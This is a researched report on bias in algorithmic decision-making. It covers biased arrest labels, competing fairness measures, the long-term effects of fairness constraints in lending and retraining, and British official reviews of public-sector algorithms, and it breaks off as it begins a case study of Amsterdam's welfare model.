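Most tools described as predicting crime predict arrest, because nobody has a full list of who commits crimes. US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

Suppose that, according to arrest records, 20% of one group and 10% of another reoffended. Perhaps 40% of both groups reoffended, and police caught half the offenders in the first group but only a quarter in the second. Or perhaps 40% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffended, and police caught half the offenders in each. An accurate correction would give both groups the same average score in the first case, but would leave one group's average twice as high as the other's in the second. The arrest records would be the same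 in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can show which correction is right.

Mayson writes that a racial gap in arrest rates may reflect distortion in the data or a real difference in offending, and she complains that people on each side of the debate tend to assume one or the other without saying so. Cannabis arrests are a fairly clear case of distortion, since Black and white Americans use the drug at about the same rate but police arrest Black people much more often. Violent crime is harder to judge. Mayson cites researchers who believe that arrests for violence reflect real differences in offending, but she takes no position. She attributes any such differences to segregation and poverty, and rejects the idea that one race is innately more criminal.

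Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting a different outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that there is "no easy solution" when arrests are the only data available, but note that arrests for violence are probably less distorted than arrests for minor offences. Mayson replies that even arrests for violence may be skewed, for example if white communities report domestic violence less often. Violence is also hard to predict because it is rare, and Pennsylvania's commission concluded that it could not do so accurately enough to give judges the scores.

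The lack of an unbiased record is a problem of evidence, so new evidence can sometimes solve it. Lum and Isaac used a survey of drug use to check Oakland's arrest records, and the health-care researchers used diagnoses to check a score based on cost. Without such a check, adjusting the data only makes it resemble whatever past the developer finds plausible. Mayson thinks courts and police should then stop predicting the outcome, whether by software or human judgement.

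### Measures that accept the existing gap

Even perfect labels would not settle how much of an existing inequality a model should reproduce. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicts every label correctly is certain to satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a model could fail it.

In the invented promotion files, the company promoted 40% of men and 25% of women. A model that predicted those decisions perfectly would make no errors, so its false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV would be the same for both sexes. An auditor who used only those measures would find nothing wrong, although the model had reproduced the whole gap. Comparing the shares of men and women selected would reveal it.

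Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving. These include equal error rates, equal PPV and calibration, so both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on measures that take the labels as given. Both rules for the bank loan count as bias transforming.

That last result shows a weakness in the labels "preserving" and "transforming". The rule about men and women on equal incomes doesn't change how the pay gap affects lending, yet it counts as transforming because the bank has to choose income explicitly as the factor that matters. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers could choose whichever factor suits them, and want organisations to publish the choice so that others can challenge it. They also warn against equalising loan approvals blindly. If a bank lends to people who can't repay because of low pay, more of them may go bankrupt,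 which would deepen the inequality.

England's exam grades in 2020 show how a public body can make this choice. The pandemic had stopped exams, so the regulator used an algorithm that adjusted grades to match each school's past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak results got lower marks than they deserved, and this disproportionately affected pupils from ethnic minorities. According to Wachter and colleagues, the algorithm worked as its designers intended. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lists several aims the algorithm had to balance, including consistency between years and between schools, and a grade that reflected each pupil's own ability. Correcting for unequal opportunities was not among them, because people saw that as outside an exam body's job. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers' predictions, which left the inequality between schools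 unchanged.

Wachter and colleagues recommend transforming measures because they read EU non-discrimination law as aiming both to ensure equal treatment and to reduce actual disadvantage. On their reading, an organisation that uses a preserving measure where a large disparity already exists may have to justify itself in court. They acknowledge that the law does not yet impose a general duty to reduce inequality. Weerts (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, finds that judges and computer scientists both often leave their moral assumptions unstated.

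This argument shows that a developer who picks a bias-preserving fairness measure has made a political choice, even if it felt like a technical one. It doesn't show that equal outcomes are impossible, since a company can equalise its selection rates whenever it likes. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their case depends on regarding at least some existing inequality as wrong.

### Prediction as a mirror

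Mayson argues that the problem lies in "the nature of prediction itself", not just in the choice of measure. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. Prediction relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past unless somebody intervenes. If an event happened more often to one group, an accurate model will predict it more often for that group. Abandoning software would not help, because a judge's intuition also relies on the past and reflects it less clearly.

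She uses a study by the criminologist Richard Berk to show how forcing predictions to be equal can cause harm. Berk adjusted juvenile-justice data so that a model would predict arrests for violence at the same rate for Black and white young people. The model then missed 92% of the white and 98% of the Black young people whom police later arrested for violence. Most violence occurs between people of the same race, so if those arrests reflect real crimes, Black victims would suffer most from the missed predictions.

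Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal is consistent with Mayson's claim, because the model accurately reflected how well the manager's hires had performed. Mayson's claim applies to whatever event a model predicts, so developers can still choose a different label.

Her argument therefore proves only that accurate predictions have to differ between groups when the predicted event really is more common in one of them. An institution still has to decide what to do with those predictions.

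### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that fairness measures conflict, but deny that this prevents good decisions. They think the measures are poor guides anyway. For example, a bank could score people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, and refuse reliable Black borrowers who live in risky areas, yet its scores could still be calibrated for each racial group. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) raises the related worry that a fairness measure may stop being a good measure once developers optimise for it. The tool that equalised its error rates by wrongly flagging 210 extra people is an extreme example.

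They propose that an institution estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, using race or sex where that helps, and then apply one threshold to everybody. The institution sets the threshold from stated costs and benefits. For example, a lender that earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £4,000 on a default breaks even at a 20% risk of default, so it should lend to anyone below that.

Treating people with the same risk alike can still produce different error rates between groups. Suppose every applicant has either a 10% or a 40% risk of default, and the lender refuses everyone with the higher risk. In a group of 1,000 people split evenly between the two levels, it refuses 40% of those who would have repaid. In another group of 1,000, where only 200 people have the higher risk, it refuses 14% of those who would have repaid. To equalise these rates, the lender would have to refuse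 some lower-risk people in the second group or accept some higher-risk people in the first.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the impossibility result rules out fair decisions, but somebody still has to judge how harmful each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. If this ratio is *c*, a court that wants to minimise total harm should detain people whose risk is above 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 28% for the low estimate and 6% for the high one, so the 200 women with a 20% risk would be released under the low estimate but jailed under the high one.

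A human judge never has to state such a ratio, but software needs an explicit rule. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation sees some benefit in leaving the ratio unstated, because that allows for individual circumstances. It argues that data scientists should not make these choices alone, and that the choices are legitimate only if society accepts them.

The single threshold also depends on sound labels, and it works best when one decision has little effect on the next. Corbett-Davies and Goel say a single threshold may be the wrong policy when wider or longer-term effects outweigh the immediate ones. For example, a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. Reinforcing bias creates this situation, as when the plumber's income fell after the bank refused her a loan.

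## Why may a corrected system become biased again?

A lender can test a correction only on records it already has. Once the corrected model starts approving different people, the loans change those people's finances and the lender's future records. A rule that treated two groups equally in the test may treat them unequally a year later, or keep treating them equally while leaving one of them worse off. Pagan and colleagues suggest that corrections fail this way because their designers assume the system won't change.

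### When more loans lower credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. In its simulations, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even, 80% if it again earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £4,000 on a default.

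Suppose 900 people from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group apply for loans, and the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. In the advantaged group, 70% of applicants have a 90% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. In the disadvantaged group, 20 people have a 90% chance, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. If the bank only wants profit, it lends only to people with a 90% chance, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group.

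Now a regulator requires equal approval rates. The most profitable way to comply is to keep approving 70% of the large group and raise the small group's rate to match.

| Share of disadvantaged group approved | Loans repaid | Defaults | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 32 | 8 | +12 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 70% (equal approval) | 44 | 26 | −6 |

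A moderate increase in lending helps the group, but lending enough to equalize approval rates lowers its average credit score. A check on launch day would show equal approval rates, so the system would pass. When the same people apply again, more of them will be bad risks, and keeping approval rates equal will cost the bank more than it did the first time.

The harm depends partly on the size of the group. Losses on loans to a small group barely affect the bank's total profit, so the bank will accept them to keep lending to the large group. If the groups were equal in size, the bank would have no reason to set the shared rate above 40%, though it would then refuse many reliable applicants in the advantaged group.

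Liu and colleagues also tested "equality of opportunity", which requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. In the invented example, this harms the disadvantaged group more than equal approval does. The bank would approve about 78% of the group, and the group's average score would fall by about 11 points. But when Liu and colleagues used about 300,000 real American credit scores from 2003, with the same four-to-one ratio of loss to profit, equal approval lowered Black applicants' average score and equality of opportunity did not. With a ratio of ten to one, neither criterion lowered it. They conclude that no general rule can determine which criterion gives better outcomes.

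The model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. In the example, each refusal would have to lower an applicant's score by more than 33 points for equal approval to do better than the profit-seeking policy. Liu and colleagues think the real effect of a refusal on a credit score is small compared with that of a default. But a credit score doesn't measure all of a person's welfare, and the plumber who could not buy a van was harmed in a way that her credit file may never show.

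The result also depends on whether the bank's estimates are right. If the 60 people the bank gave a 40% chance of repaying really have a 70% chance, equal approval would raise the group's average score by about 14 points, more than the profit-seeking policy does. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that underestimating a group widens the range of cases in which fairness rules help it. The same correction can therefore repair data bias but backfire when the problem is systems bias, and the bank may not know which problem it has.

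### A hundred rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues followed only one round of decisions. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the model to many rounds, and one of them, Srinivasan, described the results in a company article, *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). Over 100 steps, a simulated bank that followed equality of opportunity made significantly more loans to the disadvantaged group than a profit-seeking bank did, but the group's credit scores fell further behind. Whether the rule helped the group depends on whether loans or credit scores better measure its welfare.

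The simulation also showed a problem with checking fairness once a year. Suppose a bank approves 50% of would-be repayers in both groups in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 100 would-be repayers in the first year and 300 in the second, while Group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B, even though the approval rates were equal each year. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in separate sets of figures changes when the sets are combined.

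Other models give more hopeful results. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, a 2019 paper that also used credit scores, equal approval temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. Xueru Zhang and colleagues explained such differences in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*. Approval can give people a "leg-up" that helps them qualify next time, but easier approval can also weaken their motivation to qualify. In their model, fairness rules help when the leg-up effect is stronger.

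Applicants may also give up. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated borrowers who leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. If the people a bank wrongly refuses stop applying, its measured error rate can fall even though it has not approved any more people.

### Retraining that settles on an unequal outcome

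Retraining seems a natural response to a changing population, since a newer model uses newer evidence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this works. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The paper's example is the outcome loop in which a bank's higher interest charges make default more likely.

Suppose the bank lends to everyone and charges more interest when predicted risk is higher, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the actual default rate for each point of predicted risk. Without this effect, 12% of one group and 6% of another would default. The bank corrects its model so that it predicts 10% for both groups, so both pay the same interest. The actual default rates are then 16% and 10%.

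If the bank retrains on these results without repeating the correction, the model predicts a 16% default rate for the first group. The bank then charges that group more interest, which raises its default rate to 18.4%. The rate rises to 19.4% and then 19.7% in the next two rounds, and it approaches 20%. The other group stays at 10%. Retraining has undone the correction, and the gap between the groups approaches 10 points, compared with 6 without the interest effect.

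Once the predicted default rate reaches 20%, further retraining doesn't change it, because a prediction of 20% produces a default rate of 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. An auditor would find its predictions accurate for both groups, even though the bank's own charges cause part of the gap between them.

In this example, retraining can also correct a wrong starting estimate. If the bank began by wrongly predicting 20% for the second group, its later predictions would be 14%, 11.6% and 10.6%, moving back towards 10%. But retraining still enlarges the real difference between the groups.

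Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if three conditions hold. A small change to the model must cause only a limited change in the population, and the function that training minimises must be both smooth and strongly convex, meaning sufficiently curved. In the bank example, the conditions require a figure below 1, and it is 0.4. If it were above 1, each round would raise the prediction by more than the last. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the conditions fails, and large neural networks generally don't meet the strong convexity condition. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, but a recession would change the population even if the model stayed the same.

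Choosing the model that is most accurate after its predictions have changed people's outcomes doesn't ensure fairness either. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formula works for two groups of people. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of the other would succeed if nobody acted on the predictions, and each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual rate 0.2 points in the same direction. Repeated retraining settles at 25% and 75%. The model with the lowest error predicts 17% and 83%, and pushes the actual rates to about 23% and 77%. Its error is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when success rates are closer to 0% or 100%, so maximizing accuracy widens the gap between the groups.

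### Kentucky's bail recommendations

People who use a model can also undo a correction, even if nobody retrains the model. Kentucky has used a formula to score defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. The state later added recommendations about bail. Because the scores already existed, the economist Alex Albright could separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the scores.

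Recommending lenient bail increased judges' use of it by about 50%. Albright argues that this is because judges who follow a recommendation avoid some of the blame if a release goes wrong.

But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Judges in different counties also responded differently to the same scores, which widened racial differences across the state. Differences between counties can have this effect even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants, another has 50 of each, and judges in both grant lenient bail to 40% of them. With the recommendations, the rate rises to 80% in the first county and 50% in the second. Statewide, 69% of the white defendants and 55% of the Black defendants now get lenient bail, up from 40% for both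 groups.

Kentucky's recommendations were not a debiasing method, so the case is only indirect evidence about such methods. But it shows why testing a model's output is not enough. An auditor who compared only the recommendations would find that defendants with the same score had received the same advice.

### Taking chances on people to learn about them

One response is deliberate exploration, in which an organisation sometimes accepts people its model would reject to learn how they do. This addresses selective labels directly. Suppose a model estimates that applicants in a group have a 70% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 85%. A lender that requires 80% will reject them and never discover the mistake. If it lends to 100 of them anyway, about 85 will repay, the lender will make £25,000, and its next model will approve similar people.

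Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman applied this idea to hiring, using past applications to a Fortune 500 company. Their CV-screening program gave extra credit to candidates whose quality it could predict less reliably, because they might be better than expected. The interviewees it selected were more likely to be hired than those chosen under the company's existing practice, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A conventional model also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

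The study relied on past records, so the researchers had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done. The program also learned from the company's hiring decisions, so if interviewers were prejudiced, exploration would teach the program their prejudice more precisely. And if a group really has a lower chance of success because of existing inequality, exploration will only confirm that lower chance.

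Exploration can also harm both the organisation and other people. An unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours and perhaps takes a place from another candidate. If the lender's estimate of 70% was right, its experiment loses £50,000 and 30 borrowers default, each losing 150 points from their credit score. The borrowers probably did not know that they were part of an experiment. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, mention bail decisions based on a coin flip as a case where exploration raises ethical concerns. The court could jail a defendant at random or release someone who then harms another person.

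### Choosing a policy for its later effects

The other response is to optimise for what happens after the decision. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) survey many such methods in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* and warn that off-the-shelf fairness corrections may not achieve long-term fairness.

Liu and colleagues propose that a bank maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the lending example, the best policy is to approve 40% of the group, which costs the bank £10,000. To set this policy, the bank has to know how a loan will change each applicant's score. The policy would also fail a test for equal approval, because 70% of the other group still get loans.

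*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to train a model under limits on its later effects. The method requires a measure of how an earlier model's decisions affected each person in the data, such as a borrower's savings a year after the loan. Few lenders are likely to record this for people they refused. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look further ahead and choose policies that lead to a fair long-term equilibrium. Such methods need a model of how decisions change people, which Valdrighi and colleagues say can be highly complex, and errors in that model will harm the people it misdescribes.

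Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a fairer policy might eventually benefit the lender too. They gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the bank's objective, chose the best policy for each weight on existing data, and simulated how 500,000 applicants' scores would change. In one set of tests, fairness meant reducing refusals in whichever group had the most. In these tests, a repaid loan added 75 points to an applicant's score, a default removed 150 and a refusal removed 50. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight was at least as good for both fairness and the bank and better for one of them. At 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from a score of about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change.

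This is compatible with the harm that Liu and colleagues found. People just below the bank's break-even point are still likely to repay, and those who repay become better customers, much as the first 20 extra loans in the example raised the group's average. The benefit disappeared when Valdrighi and colleagues defined fairness as equal refusal rates. Under that definition, the bank also tightened its standard for white applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

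The analysis covers one round of changes and treats credit records as accurate. It also suggests that accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. In an extreme test, scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased from zero, Black applicants got more loans and their average chance of repaying fell. Yet the bank's later decisions became more accurate, because it was now correct to refuse borrowers whose scores had dropped after a default.

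## What have official reviews of public-sector algorithms concluded?

Two official British reviews in 2020 concluded that public bodies could not rely on technical methods alone to deal with bias. Both called for public bodies to be more open about the algorithms they use and to check how those algorithms affect different groups. The reviews relied mainly on interviews, written evidence, commissioned research and opinion polls, and neither reported auditing a public system in use. Their findings are therefore better evidence of what well-informed people believed in 2019 and 2020 than of how biased public systems were.

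### Fifty meetings and a poll

The earlier review is *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on the conduct of public office-holders in England. The Committee looked at whether AI threatened the seven principles that office-holders must follow. It was most concerned about openness, accountability and objectivity, which includes making decisions without discrimination or bias.

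The Committee's members and staff held 50 meetings and calls, ran three roundtables and received written material from 20 people and organisations. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,016 British adults for the Committee in June 2019 and ran two focus groups, one with members of the public and one with front-line officials. The Committee lists no software tests among its methods. It had little software to test because most of the projects it saw were still in development or on trial. Other projects were hard to find, and even people who worked closely with the government on AI policy complained that they could not find out which departments were using AI.

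The survey measured attitudes, and none of its questions mentioned bias. Only 22% of people were comfortable with AI predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend, to help decide on release, while 53% were comfortable with AI diagnosing cancer from scans. Participants in the two focus groups raised biased profiling as soon as they heard about predictive policing. Most thought data bias was a bigger problem than software whose decisions could not be explained, but two groups are too few to represent the whole country.

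The Committee used "data bias" both for unrepresentative samples and for prejudice inherited from past decisions. Its examples included a skin-cancer detector trained only on white skin and a recruitment program that learns from biased recruiters. Using one name for both problems obscures the fact that more data would help only the detector.

The Committee also wrote that such a program would "inevitably replicate" the recruiters' bias, and cited Amazon's tool as a real example. But Dastin did not report that Amazon's recruiters were prejudiced, and Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal shows that replication is not inevitable.

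The Committee warned several times that AI could amplify discrimination, but it never traced a feedback loop step by step. Its closest example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language from Twitter users in 2016.

### Did technical solutions exist?

The Committee on Standards in Public Life put its view most bluntly in a blog post, *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), which said, "Technical 'solutions' to bias do not yet exist". The Committee's report, published the same day, was milder. It said that data scientists had described several methods to the Committee but doubted that any system could be completely free of bias, and that there was general agreement that technical solutions needed more research.

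The blog post was right if "solutions" means a general method that any council or police force could apply to any system. Even the later method of editing a language model's activations is not that general. But researchers had already reported large improvements in facial-analysis programs and in the American health-care program in 2019, so the post was wrong if the word means methods that greatly reduce bias in a particular system.

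The Committee heard several doubts about deleting or cleaning data. Technologists recommended leaving race, sex and age out of predictive models, but expected this to achieve little because other data act as proxies for them. Marion Oswald, a legal academic, said a draft police tool had raised "red flags" because it counted how often police had stopped and searched someone.

Some proxies for sex or ethnicity would be very hard to find. The Committee imagined a model that analyses police interviews and treats a defensive tone as a sign that a suspect will reoffend. If officers have questioned men and people from ethnic minorities more aggressively, a suspect's tone partly reflects how the officers behaved. Checking the data for an ethnicity column would not reveal this. Removing data can also make a model less fair. For example, women reoffend at lower rates than men, so a model without data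 on sex can overestimate their risk.

Sana Khareghani, who led the government's Office for AI, asked whose rules people would use to decide which records make a dataset biased. Some witnesses preferred larger and more diverse datasets, but a thousand more interviews by the same officers would not fix the defensive tone.

### Know the bias or withdraw the system

Witnesses thought it implausible to ban every system that showed some bias. The Committee therefore advised public bodies always to know how their systems are biased and who is most affected. Oliver Buckley, then executive director of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, suggested treating ignorance of bias as the offence. An organisation would have to find out how its system was biased and justify how it used the results, and others could challenge that justification.

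Officials could then limit what a biased system does or withdraw it from front-line services. The Committee wrote that they should be prepared to remove a system entirely if it "persistently produces biased results". It also recommended periodically retesting models on different demographic groups.

This advice is sensible but hard to follow. A police force cannot learn how its forecasts are biased from its own arrest records alone, and would need outside evidence such as a survey of victims. The Committee also did not say how large a bias had to be, or how long it had to last, before officials should act. None of its 15 formal recommendations includes the advice to withdraw a system, although one is that service providers should monitor and evaluate the systems they use.

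Witnesses stressed diverse teams most, because a team from a single demographic group may be less likely to notice discrimination. The Committee offered no measurement of how much diversity helps. A more diverse team might well have noticed the missing photographs of dark skin, but it could not have made promotion records more equal when the company really had promoted fewer women.

The Committee thought existing law and ordinary risk management could deal with most of the problem. Witnesses called the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality, the best tool for dealing with data bias. But nobody had published specific guidance on how equality law applied to automated decisions, so the Committee asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces that law, to write some.

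### The case for AI over officials

Policy experts also gave the Committee three reasons not to judge AI too harshly. One was that software can reveal discrimination that people have long complained about but could not measure. Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said that machine learning had exposed some bias "which has always been there".

In 1988, the UK Commission for Racial Equality found that a medical school had discriminated by using a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. The school had developed the program to match the decisions of its admissions staff, which it did 90–95% of the time. The program was biased against women and people with non-European names. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thinks that without the program, probably nobody would have demonstrated the staff's bias. The school still admitted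 a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools, so its intake alone might have made it look fairer than most.

The experts also pointed out that people are biased. Simon McDougall, of the data protection regulator, said that public bodies were "not moving from a beautiful neutral model". This is a fair objection to comparing software with a perfect official. But a program can make the same mistake across a whole country, not just in the cases one biased official handles.

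Some experts thought that AI might become more objective than people. They cited a well-known study in which judges made harsher decisions just before lunch, and a few could imagine the duty of objectivity one day requiring public bodies to use AI for some decisions. This depends on technologists learning to identify and minimise bias, a problem the Committee did not think they had solved.

### A second review, in four sectors

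Nine months later, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its own review, which covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The work took 18 months, according to *Government review calls for mandatory transparency in public sector use of algorithms* (Trendall, 2020). The Centre issued an open call for evidence, interviewed companies and commissioned a survey of public attitudes. It also paid Faculty, an AI company, to compare methods of reducing bias, and a defence think tank to study data analytics in policing. It found very few data analytics tools in use in British police forces, and most of those in local government were at an early stage.

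The Centre measured public opinion before and after the 2020 exam-grading controversy. The share of people who knew that algorithms support decisions about people rose from 57% to 62%. Among those who knew, the share who objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose from 19% to 23%. The Centre had much less evidence on bias itself and concluded that it was unclear whether algorithms carried more or less risk of bias than the human decisions they replaced.

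Its account of how bias enters a system is more detailed than the Committee's. Historical bias comes from past prejudice or social inequality, so the term covers some data bias and some systems bias. Data selection bias comes from unrepresentative samples. People can also reintroduce bias when they interpret a program's output, as Kentucky's judges did with bail recommendations.

Bias can also come from a program's design. The Centre gives the example of online job adverts that reached more men because women were more expensive to advertise to. Suppose it costs 50p to show an advert to a man and £1 to show it to a woman. A program set to get as many views as possible for £100 will show the advert to 200 men and no women, even though the prices are accurate and the employer may have no preference.

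The Centre also warns that feedback loops can amplify bias over time, for example when arrest records guide patrols. It does not estimate how often this happens or how large the effect is.

### More hope for mitigation

The Centre was more hopeful than the Committee about technical methods. It wanted organisations to use them, and argued that anyone who finds bias and can reduce it without discriminating seems to have an ethical responsibility to do so. It thought organisations mainly lacked practical guidance on choosing a method and on building, monitoring and adjusting a fairer system.

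The two bodies disagreed less than their difference in tone suggests. The Centre also wrote that no organisation should treat bias mitigation as purely technical, and it warned that correcting a model's outputs treats the symptoms of bias rather than its causes. Citing Liu and colleagues' work on lending, it added that a supposedly fair correction could increase unfairness as the population changes. The difference in tone may partly reflect how each body gathered its evidence. The Committee asked experts whether solutions existed, while the Centre paid specialists to examine particular techniques.

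Some of those techniques could break British law. Many come from the United States, where a common rule of thumb is that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. In the invented promotion files, women's promotion rate (25%) is 62.5% of men's (40%), so a tool built around this rule would flag the gap and might adjust scores to close it. But Britain's Equality Act generally forbids favouring an individual because of sex or race, even to help a disadvantaged group. The Centre thought that resampling data to make it representative would probably be lawful, but that using a protected characteristic to change a model's decision thresholds was riskier.

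A court ruling between the two reviews clarified the duty to look for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though there was no evidence that it was.

### Mandatory transparency

The Centre's main recommendation for public bodies was a legal duty of transparency whenever an algorithm had a significant influence on a significant decision about an individual. The body would have to publish how it decided to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the wider decision and what the body had done to treat people fairly.

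The Committee had made a weaker proposal, for government guidelines on disclosure, and had rejected a central register because it might be an overwhelming administrative task. Its witnesses had been frustrated by how hard it was to find out which systems existed, and the Centre's proposal would have made this easier. But the list of things to publish did not explicitly include error rates for different groups, so a council could describe its fairness checks in full without saying whether the system had passed them.

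One of the review's three independent advisers objected that the word "bias" had narrowed the inquiry. The adviser's response, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), welcomed work on bias but pointed out that the Centre's interim report had focused on statistical bias. A response on the Institute for the Future of Work's website stressed that these systems are "inherently socio-technical", so bias in them reflects wider problems in society. It called for a formal way to involve the public in weighing the trade-offs.

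This objection applies more strongly to the interim report than to the final one, in which the Centre said it could not separate algorithmic bias from biased decision-making more broadly. But the final report still set aside other kinds of unfairness, such as arbitrary or unreasonable decisions. The inquiry would not have covered a benefits system that wrongly cut payments at random, at the same rate in every group, however much harm it did.

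### What the government carried out

The government responded to the Committee's report 15 months later, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021). It responded to the eight recommendations for government and national bodies, but not to the seven for public service providers. Two months later, the UK government's *Appendix A* (2021) gave an update on the Centre's review.

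| Proposal | Position by July 2021 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on AI and equality law | Work had stopped after meetings in February 2020, but had resumed with publication planned for September 2021 |
| Mandatory, published impact assessments | No commitment; the government pointed to questions in its existing Data Ethics Framework |
| Mandatory transparency | A pilot of transparency measures, but no legal duty |
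| A clear role and independent legal status for the Centre | The government had held a consultation but had not announced a decision |
| Ethical standards in public purchasing | Guidelines in June 2020, and a new AI purchasing system with ethical requirements in September 2020 |

The government had moved fastest on guidance and purchasing, which did not require new legal duties. The Committee wanted to require every public body to complete and publish an impact assessment before using a machine-learning system, which would have given outsiders more information. It also wanted someone other than the body buying the system to set the assessment's questions, so that departments could not assess themselves on their own terms.

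In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, the Committee on Standards in Public Life (2023) welcomed the equality guidance that the Equality and Human Rights Commission published in 2022. But it said that the Centre's functions were still unclear, and that this might leave a significant gap in regulation. It also believed that most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to deal with generative AI (systems that produce text or images). It cited a November 2020 survey in which most regulators said they were at a very early stage of thinking about AI. The Committee was surveying regulators and public bodies again in 2023.

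To improve transparency, the government introduced a standard template for describing algorithms in November 2021, and in February 2024 it said all central departments would have to use it. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. The Centre did not gain the independent legal status that the Committee had supported, and in 2024 it became a unit inside a government department under a new name.

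### Simulations in Europe and incidents in Australia

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights simulated predictive policing for *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) and showed how a feedback loop can form. This result has the same limits as the urn model, because the researchers chose the crime rates and the rules for sending patrols. The agency also tested programs that detect offensive comments and found that words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "Jew" often made them rate a comment as much more offensive. This test measured how actual programs behaved, but only at one point in time, so it does not show bias growing.

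In 2026, Australia's CSIRO, which argues that much bias originates outside the model, instead studied reported AI incidents. Unlike simulations, incident reports can show where a known failure began. But they leave out systems that worked and failures that nobody noticed, so they cannot show how common bias is. They are also likely to miss slow feedback loops, in which each refusal or patrol looks reasonable and the inequality appears only when someone compares several years of decisions.

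## What happened when public bodies tested their own systems?

In five well-documented cases from Europe and the United States, officials, researchers or campaigners reported that a public system treated groups unequally. Nobody tracked the inequality over several rounds of decisions, so the cases are better evidence of inherited bias than of growing bias. In the fullest trial of a technical fix, Amsterdam's engineers removed one bias from a welfare model, but the opposite bias appeared when the city used the model on real applicants.

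### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to the city's investigators. They may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and the investigation may delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

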